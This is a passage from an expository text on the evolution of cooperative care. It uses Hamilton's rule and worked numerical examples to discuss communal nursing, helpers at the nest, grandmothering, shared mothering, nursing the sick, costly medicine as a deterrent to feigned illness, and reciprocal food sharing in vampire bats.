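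The threshold shows why a mother's inability to recognise her own pups can have this effect. If she cannot tell the pups apart, each is worth s + (1 − s)r to her, so she does best to help whichever gains most. Suppose that a portion of care is worth 1 to a heavy pup and 1.5 to a light one, that her own pups are heavy and the other mother's are light, and that s and r are both 1/4. If she can recognise her pups, she compares 1 for her own with 1.5 × 1/4 = 0.375 for the other mother's, and feeds her own. If she cannot, she compares 0.44 for a heavy pup with 0.66 for a light one, and feeds the light one.

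The argument requires that a mother cannot tell from a pup's weight whether it is hers. If a well-fed mother thought a heavy pup had a 40% chance of being hers and a light pup a 10% chance, she would value the care at 0.55 for the heavy pup and 0.49 for the light one, and should favour the heavy pup. The well-fed mothers did the opposite, so either they did not use weight as a clue or the light pups gained much more from care than in this example.

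Ignorance does not remove all conflict from mongoose groups. Ferrari and König mention evidence that the threat of eviction helps to keep cooperation stable among mongooses, but they found no counterpart in mice. When a female mongoose is evicted, several other adults remain to raise the pups, whereas a mouse who drives out her only partner has to feed every pup in the nest alone.

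## Help from non-parents and care of the sick

Every mother in a joint nest has pups there, so some of her milk goes to her own young immediately. Many other carers get no such immediate benefit. A young bird may feed its parents' next brood, a grandmother may feed her daughter's children, and people nurse the sick. The carer makes a sacrifice now, and the benefit goes to a relative or comes back much later, when the carer inherits a territory or needs care itself. Models therefore need a common unit to compare a meal given today with a territory gained next year. Biologists use reproductive value, the genetic contribution an individual can expect to make to the population in the distant future.

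### Helpers at the nest

In many birds and mammals and some fish, grown offspring stay with their parents and help to raise younger siblings. Unlike sterile worker ants, these helpers can still breed later, so *The evolution of cooperative breeding in family groups* describes helping as a trade-off between present and future reproduction.

Wild and Koykka (2014), in *Inclusive-fitness logic of cooperative breeding with benefits of natal philopatry*, model a breeder that raises one offspring a season on its territory. The offspring survives with probability p, or q if an older half-sibling helps. The breeder survives to the next season with probability σ and a helper with probability s. Non-helping offspring leave and become floaters, which wait for a territory of their own. A helper stays for one season. If its mother dies in that time, it inherits the territory, and otherwise it leaves too.

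Suppose first that only helpers can inherit. Selection then favours helping if

(q − p)/4 + s(p + σ) − 1 > 0.

Suppose that p = 0.5, σ = 0.7 and s = 0.8, and that a surviving newborn has a reproductive value of 1. A breeder lives for 3.33 seasons on average, so a territory is worth p/(1 − σ) = 1.67. A helper has an 80% chance of surviving, and if it does, it has a 30% chance of inheriting the territory and a 70% chance of leaving a year late. Staying is therefore worth 0.8 × (0.3 × 1.67 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.96, while leaving at once is worth 1, so the cost of helping is 0.04. Half-siblings have a relatedness of 1/4, so for selection to favor helping, it must raise the sibling's chance of survival by more than 0.04/(1/4) = 0.16.

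The critical ratio is still 4, as Hamilton's rule gives for half-siblings, but the cost is now 1 − s(p + σ), which depends on three survival probabilities. In this example, the cost is negative if s is above 0.83. An offspring then gains by staying even if it contributes nothing, and the ratio b/c is no longer useful.

In the second version of the model, any surviving offspring can inherit when its mother dies, but a helper takes precedence over a newborn. Helpers now compete with the siblings they raise. The condition becomes

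¼[q(s(1 − p) + σ(1 − s)) − pσ] + p + sσ − 1 > 0.

The table gives the lowest q at which selection favours helping, again with p = 0.5 and σ = 0.7.

| helper's chance of survival, s | only helpers inherit | any surviving offspring can inherit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | none is enough | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | any |

Helping is easier to favour in every row, despite competition between siblings. An offspring decides whether to help only if its mother is still alive, and its alternative is to become a floater. Floaters are worth only 0.71 here, because some newborns inherit territories without leaving. With s = 0.8, staying is worth 0.8, a gain of 0.09. The loss from displacing a younger half-sibling is about 0.03 if help has no effect on survival, so competition harms the helper's relatives by less than the helper gains. Wild and Koykka point to another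 reason helping is easier to favour, which is that the sibling a helper has helped can still inherit if the helper dies.

The benefit and cost cannot be separated in this version, because a unit of extra survival for the sibling is worth more if the sibling later inherits than if the helper displaces it. Which happens depends on whether the helper and the mother survive. Computer simulations in which the tendency to leave evolved over 10,000 seasons agreed with both conditions, except in small populations or where the predicted advantage was slight.

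Some values of q in the table are below p, so selection would favour a "helper" that lowered its sibling's survival. Such an offspring stays for the territory. The model cannot separate staying from helping, although Siberian jays often stay with their parents without helping. Wild and Korb (2017) treated staying and helping as successive steps in *Evolution of delayed dispersal and subsequent emergence of helping, with implications for cooperative breeding*.

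### Larger groups and harsh conditions

A helper may also gain because the young it raises make the group larger and safer. Biologists call this group augmentation. If each extra young animal is worth g to the helper by improving the helper's survival, the condition becomes roughly b(r + g) > c. The critical ratio is 4 for a half-sibling with g = 0 or an unrelated helper with g = 0.25, and 2 for a half-sibling with g = 0.25.

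García Ruiz, Quiñones and Taborsky (2022), in *The evolution of cooperative breeding by direct and indirect fitness effects*, simulated the evolution of staying and helping as two separate traits. In their model, helping raised the breeder's fecundity and lowered the helper's survival. To isolate the effect of kinship, they ran the model both with relatedness building up naturally in groups and with that buildup blocked.

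Offspring evolved to stay mainly because of the direct benefits of living in a group, while help evolved mainly through kin selection. In harsh environments, however, group augmentation was enough for help to evolve among unrelated animals. Staying and helping also reinforced each other, since helpers enlarge the group and a larger group is a better place to stay. Animals that could adjust their behaviour with age stayed long enough to benefit from the group's safety but left in time to avoid competing with relatives for the breeding position. The best age for leaving depends on the environment, according to the University of Bern's *Unselfish behavior has evolutionary reasons*.

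A later model gives kinship a smaller role. *Fitness drivers of division of labor in vertebrates* separates help into feeding the young and defending them, and varies baseline mortality from 0.1 in benign environments to 0.3 in harsh ones. It finds that the survival benefits of larger groups are the main driver of help, and that relatedness only makes the division of labour more stable. Both models assume that larger groups survive better. The later one also assumes that breeders are most productive when helpers share the two kinds of work about equally, so the results may differ partly because the models define help differently.

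Experiments on the cichlid fish *Neolamprologus pulcher* support a role for group size. García Ruiz (2022), in *Mechanisms that shape the evolution of cooperative breeding*, controlled for kinship and found that subordinate fish, if they were large, defended eggs against a predator more in small groups than in big ones, as expected if an extra member is worth more to a small group. In another experiment, breeders' coercion was crucial in getting subordinates to care for eggs, but less important when the subordinates were relatives. Coercion lowers the threshold in a different way, because a fish that refuses to help may lose its place in the territory.

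Long-tailed tits are a simpler case, because a helper inherits neither a territory nor a mate. *Ecological and demographic drivers of kin‐directed cooperation in a social bird* reports that a male fledgling's chance of joining the local population is 16% without helpers, 22% with one, 28% with two, 35% with three and 43% with four. In a brood with four male fledglings, the first helper therefore adds 0.24 recruits, which are worth as much to an uncle as 0.12 recruits of his own. Earlier work on these birds found that helping lowered a helper's later survival, after accounting for the fact that only birds in good condition helped. No direct benefit offset this cost, so the benefit to relatives has to make up for all of it.

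### Grandmothers

Women usually live for many years after their last birth. The grandmother hypothesis explains this by the help they give. A grandmother who feeds a weaned grandchild frees its mother to have another baby sooner. But few other species have females that regularly live long after they stop breeding. The main examples are pilot whales and killer whales. In *Evolutionary stability and the rarity of grandmothering*, Field and Bonsall (2017) asked why this help is so rare if it is so valuable.

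In their model, a child is weaned at age τ₁ and becomes independent at age τ₂, and conceiving and carrying a baby takes β years on average. A mother without help raises each child to independence before trying to conceive the next, so she gives birth every β + τ₂ years. If a grandmother takes over the child's care at weaning, the interval shortens to β + τ₁ years. She can care for α grandchildren at a time, each from a different one of her children.

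For grandmothering to persist, it must do better than continuing to have children. Over L years, a woman who continues has L/(β + τ₂) children. A grandmother gives these up, and each family she helps has L/(β + τ₁) children instead of L/(β + τ₂). A grandchild counts half as much as a child, so the extra grandchildren must be more than twice as many as the children she forgoes. This gives

α > 2(β + τ₁)/(τ₂ − τ₁).

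Field and Bonsall use β = 1 and τ₁ = 2 for ancestral humans. If children become independent at 5, a woman forgoes two children in 12 years, and each family she helps has four children instead of two. Helping two families only breaks even, so she must help more than two.

This condition is a threshold of 2 on b/c. The condition for grandmothering to arise concerns time instead. A grandmother must live long enough after her last fertile year to bring at least one weaned child to independence, or the child will probably die with her. Her remaining life must therefore exceed τ₂ − τ₁.

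| age at independence, τ₂ | grandchildren she must look after at a time (more than) | years she must live after fertility ends (more than) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 9 |

The product of the two thresholds is 2(β + τ₁), or 6 years, whatever the age of independence, so halving one doubles the other. The longer a child depends on others after weaning, the more time its mother saves by handing it over, but the longer the grandmother must live. Field and Bonsall also describe this as a conflict between generations, because a longer period of care suits the grandchild and a shorter one suits the grandmother.

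They conclude that grandmothering should be rare, because both thresholds are realistic only at intermediate values of τ₂. The mathematics alone does not establish this, since both thresholds are minimums and a species with long-lived females who can each look after several grandchildren easily meets both. The model does explain why a change in one trait is seldom enough. According to the grandmother hypothesis, humans met both thresholds because drier environments made our ancestors rely on plant foods that adults could gather and young children could not, and one old woman could feed several children. Chimpanzees can live long enough to meet the time threshold, but few live that long.

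### Mothers in early human groups

Mothers can also help each other. *Who Was Helping?* (Bell, Hinde and Newson, 2013) models three kinds of mother in early human groups. Independent mothers raise their children alone, cooperative mothers share care, including nursing, with another mother, and opportunistic mothers accept care but give none. Sharing care lets mothers forage without a baby and shortens the interval between births, which is five years for independent mothers in the model.

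Since nobody knows the values for early humans, Bell and colleagues drew them at random from plausible ranges. A child's baseline chance of surviving to adulthood was between 0.5 and 0.75, and a mother's chance of surviving each year was between 0.90 and 0.99. No study had measured the effect of shared care on a child's survival, so they let it range from −0.5 to 0.5.

When mothers met at random, cooperation and opportunism could each be stable once common, as in repeated games between tit-for-tat players and defectors. Cooperation took over from most starting frequencies. When relatives met slightly more often than chance, it spread from any starting frequency.

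Two quantities that are not part of b/c explain this result. The first is the time a cooperative mother spends looking for a partner, during which opportunists may exploit her. If 5% of mothers cooperate, she meets 20 on average to find one who does. If a tenth of her meetings are guaranteed to be with other cooperators, as they might be among kin, she needs about seven. The second is how long the relationship lasts. If it ends when either mother dies, it lasts about 5 years on average when each survives a year with probability 0.90, 10 years at 0.95 and 50 at 0.99. A long relationship makes up for a long search, but it also magnifies the effect of care, so if shared care harms children substantially, long-lived mothers lose more by it. Care that has no effect on survival still favours cooperation because it shortens the interval between births.

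The same model gave much less support to the idea that men who hunted together and each stayed with one mate made human family life possible. Men outside such coalitions fathered more children with other men's partners, and this advantage was hard to overcome unless cooperative men and women tended to pair up. But the model's assumed ranges favour mothers, because fathers could raise a child's survival by at most 0.1, while shared mothering could raise it by 0.5 and also shorten the interval between births. The model is good evidence that cooperation between mothers could evolve easily, but weaker evidence that it mattered more than fathers' help.

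### Caring for several children at once

In these models, the cost of caring for each child is either a fixed amount or an average. Weitzel, Wilson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cost in *Cost structures and socioecological conditions impact the fitness outcomes of human alloparental care* (2024). Additive costs rise by the same amount with each further child, while declining marginal costs rise by less each time. Giving food is close to the additive kind, and watching children play is closer to the declining kind.

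Suppose that care is worth 1.8 to each child and that caring for the first child costs 1. If the second and third children add only 0.5 and 0.25 to the cost, as with watching, care for all three has a benefit of 5.4 and a cost of 1.75, a ratio of 3.1. If each child adds the same cost, as with feeding, the ratio stays at 1.8. At these values, an older sibling, whose critical ratio is 2, should watch three younger siblings but not one, and should not feed any number of them.

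In the team's simulations, care from non-parents raised reproductive success in nearly all circumstances. When resources were scarce, the gains were greatest with declining costs. When resources were abundant, the type of cost made no difference, because fertility and mortality, rather than time and food, limited the number of children. This follows from measuring b and c in fitness, since saving a carer's food lowers c only if the carer would otherwise have had fewer surviving children. The team therefore expects people in poor conditions to concentrate on kinds of care that one adult can extend to many children, and practices to vary more where resources are plentiful.

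### Nursing the sick

Care for the sick can save a life. Among the Shiwiar, forager-farmers in the Ecuadorian Amazon, 90% of people in one study had at some time been unable to work for two weeks or more, and 60% for a month or more. Without care, an illness of that length would be fatal. But a carer may catch the disease and pass it on, so caring can harm others as well as the carer.

Suppose a disease kills 30% of the people who catch it, and nursing lowers a patient's risk of death to 25%. If the nurse has a 20% chance of infection, the benefit is 0.05, the cost is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and b/c is 0.83. Now suppose better care halves the risk of death to 15% and makes the patient less infectious, so the nurse's chance of infection falls to 10%. If the nurse also receives this care when ill, the benefit is 0.15, the cost is 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 and b/c is 10. Effective care raises the benefit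 and lowers the cost, but it is hard to explain how nursing began when people were bad at it. These figures leave out the people whom the nurse infects.

Kessler, Bonnell and colleagues simulated both stages in *Social Structure Facilitated the Evolution of Care-giving as a Strategy for Disease* (2018). Their communities had room for 50, 100, 150 or 200 people on 200 km², and a disease initially infected 5% to 75% of them. Care could reduce the pathogen's growth by up to 25% through food, 20% through water, 50% through help with hygiene and 20% through protection. In the effective-care model, each kind of care always had its full effect. In the ineffective-care model, the effect was a random amount up to that limit, and a new disease with random properties replaced each one that died out. A heritable trait, which the team calls intelligence, determined how well people recognised illness and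 learned to nurse, so a rise in the trait meant that selection favoured care.

They compared four social systems and ran every combination of settings 100 times:

| who gives care | ineffective care in small communities |
|---|---|
| mothers to their young only | selection against care |
| parents, and partners to each other | selection against care, more spread of disease |
| the same, plus one randomly chosen altruist | selection against care, more spread of disease |
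| mothers, siblings, grandparents, aunts, uncles, nieces, nephews and cousins | selection for care, no clear increase in spread |

In larger communities, selection worked against care in every social system, and disease spread more in all of them than it did where only mothers gave care. The social system explained 88% of the variation in how many carers a patient had, while community size and the initial share of sick people explained less than 5%. Effective care controlled disease in every system, even in larger communities.

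The systems differed in more than kinship. Relatives stopped nursing when the expected cost exceeded the benefit under a version of Hamilton's rule, but partners and altruists had to continue whatever the risk, so some of the advantage of kin groups may come from being able to stop. The simulation also did not test indirect reciprocity, because the altruist was chosen at random and did not respond to anyone's reputation. The result for small kin groups is still plausible, since a small group limits how many people a nurse can infect, and the team's range of 50 to 100 covers the community sizes that others have reconstructed for early humans.

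### Feigned illness and unpleasant medicine

A carer often cannot tell how ill someone is. *Aversive medical treatments signal a need for support* (de Barra, Cownden and Jansson, 2019) models people who ask for care they don't need. Care costs the carer c and gives a benefit b<sub>s</sub> to a sick person and a smaller benefit b<sub>h</sub> to a healthy one. By Hamilton's rule, relatives should nurse the sick and refuse the healthy if rb<sub>h</sub> < c < rb<sub>s</sub>, where r is relatedness. But a healthy person gains by asking whenever b<sub>h</sub> exceeds rc, the carer's cost weighted by relatedness. This is a much weaker condition than rb<sub>h</sub> > c, which must hold for relatives to benefit from caring for the healthy.

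Honest helpers give care and ask for it only when sick, deceptive helpers give care and always ask for it, and nonhelpers always ask and never give. Suppose that r = 1/4, that giving care has a cost of c = 1, and that care has a benefit of b<sub>s</sub> = 6 to a sick person and b<sub>h</sub> = 1 to a healthy one. Suppose also that people have as many chances to ask when healthy as when sick. Care for the sick then has a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6, above the critical ratio of 4. But deceptive helpers can still spread among honest helpers, because b<sub>h</sub> is greater than rc. Once everyone asks at every chance, half of all care goes to healthy people and the average benefit-to-cost ratio falls to 3.5. This is below 4, so nonhelpers take over and care disappears.

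Now suppose that everyone who receives care must first undergo a painful treatment that does no good and costs the patient 0.8. The benefit falls to 5.2 for the sick and 0.2 for the healthy. Since 0.2 is less than rc = 0.25, a healthy person no longer gains by asking for care. All care goes to the sick, and its benefit-to-cost ratio of 5.2 is above 4, so honest helpers can resist both other strategies. The treatment reduces the benefit to each patient, but it raises the average benefit of care from 3.5 to 5.2 because only the sick now receive it. For these values, any treatment that costs between 0.75 and 2 works, since a milder one does not deter pretenders and a harsher one leaves too little benefit to the sick.

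At a cost of 0.8, the treatment can preserve care but cannot start it, because a few honest helpers among nonhelpers would still lose. The condition involves two benefits and the frequency of each kind of request, so a single value of b/c cannot express it.

De Barra and colleagues propose this as a reason why bloodletting, purges and other harmful treatments lasted so long. Their model predicts harsher treatments where people gain more by pretending to be ill, and they cite the increasingly punitive treatment of shell shock during the First World War, when illness could keep a soldier from the front. It also predicts milder treatments where illness is easy to see, and for children, whose lost work matters less. Less obviously, it predicts that a higher cost of care can call for a milder treatment, since a pretender whose relatives bear the cost has more to lose. The team knows of no data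 that test this. People may instead have believed that bloodletting cured them, which would also explain the historical examples of harsh medicine. It would be better to test whether patients with invisible illnesses receive more family support after surgery than after an equally effective gentle treatment.

### Care between friends

Carers and patients can also swap roles over time. Vampire bats that fail to find blood may starve unless another bat shares its meal, and bats tend to share with particular companions. The model in *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping* (Leimar and Bshary, 2024) is based on this behaviour. It excludes kin selection by drawing the parents of each new group member from the whole population of at least 4,000 individuals.

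Each day, individuals that fail to find food can ask up to two others for help. Every gift strengthens the bond between giver and receiver. Individuals prefer to ask partners with whom they have strong bonds, rest near them and give them more, but they give less to a partner that has received much more than it has returned. How fast bonds grow, how much individuals give and how strongly they respond to such imbalances all evolve.

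In groups of 24 that split among six resting places, about four to each, help evolved and lengthened life considerably. An average individual needed help one day in ten. The amounts partners gave and received were correlated (0.77), but exchanges were often unequal because weaker individuals failed to find food more often. Donors gave close to their maximum from the start of a relationship instead of first testing new partners with small gifts.

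When all 24 individuals shared one resting place, help almost disappeared. Individuals had evolved to start bonds readily with newcomers, since having more partners gives them more chances of a meal. But when everyone has many partners, no single partner is important, and a donor loses little by giving less. To check this explanation, Leimar and Bshary forced individuals to prefer established partners, and substantial help then evolved in larger groups too.

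In this model, the benefit-to-cost ratio depends on the size of the gift. A small gift costs a well-fed donor almost nothing and greatly lowers a starving recipient's risk of death, but as the gift grows, the cost rises faster and the benefit levels off. Selection therefore determines how much individuals give, and that amount depends on the number of possible partners as well as on b and c.

Such exchanges also occur among birds that help at the nest. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* reports that in superb starlings, some individuals swap the roles of breeder and helper over the years. Females that stay in the group where they were born never become breeders and prefer to help kin. Immigrants of both sexes help those who have helped them, related or not. Of 47 pairs in which an immigrant male exchanged help with another immigrant, only 15 were close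 relatives.
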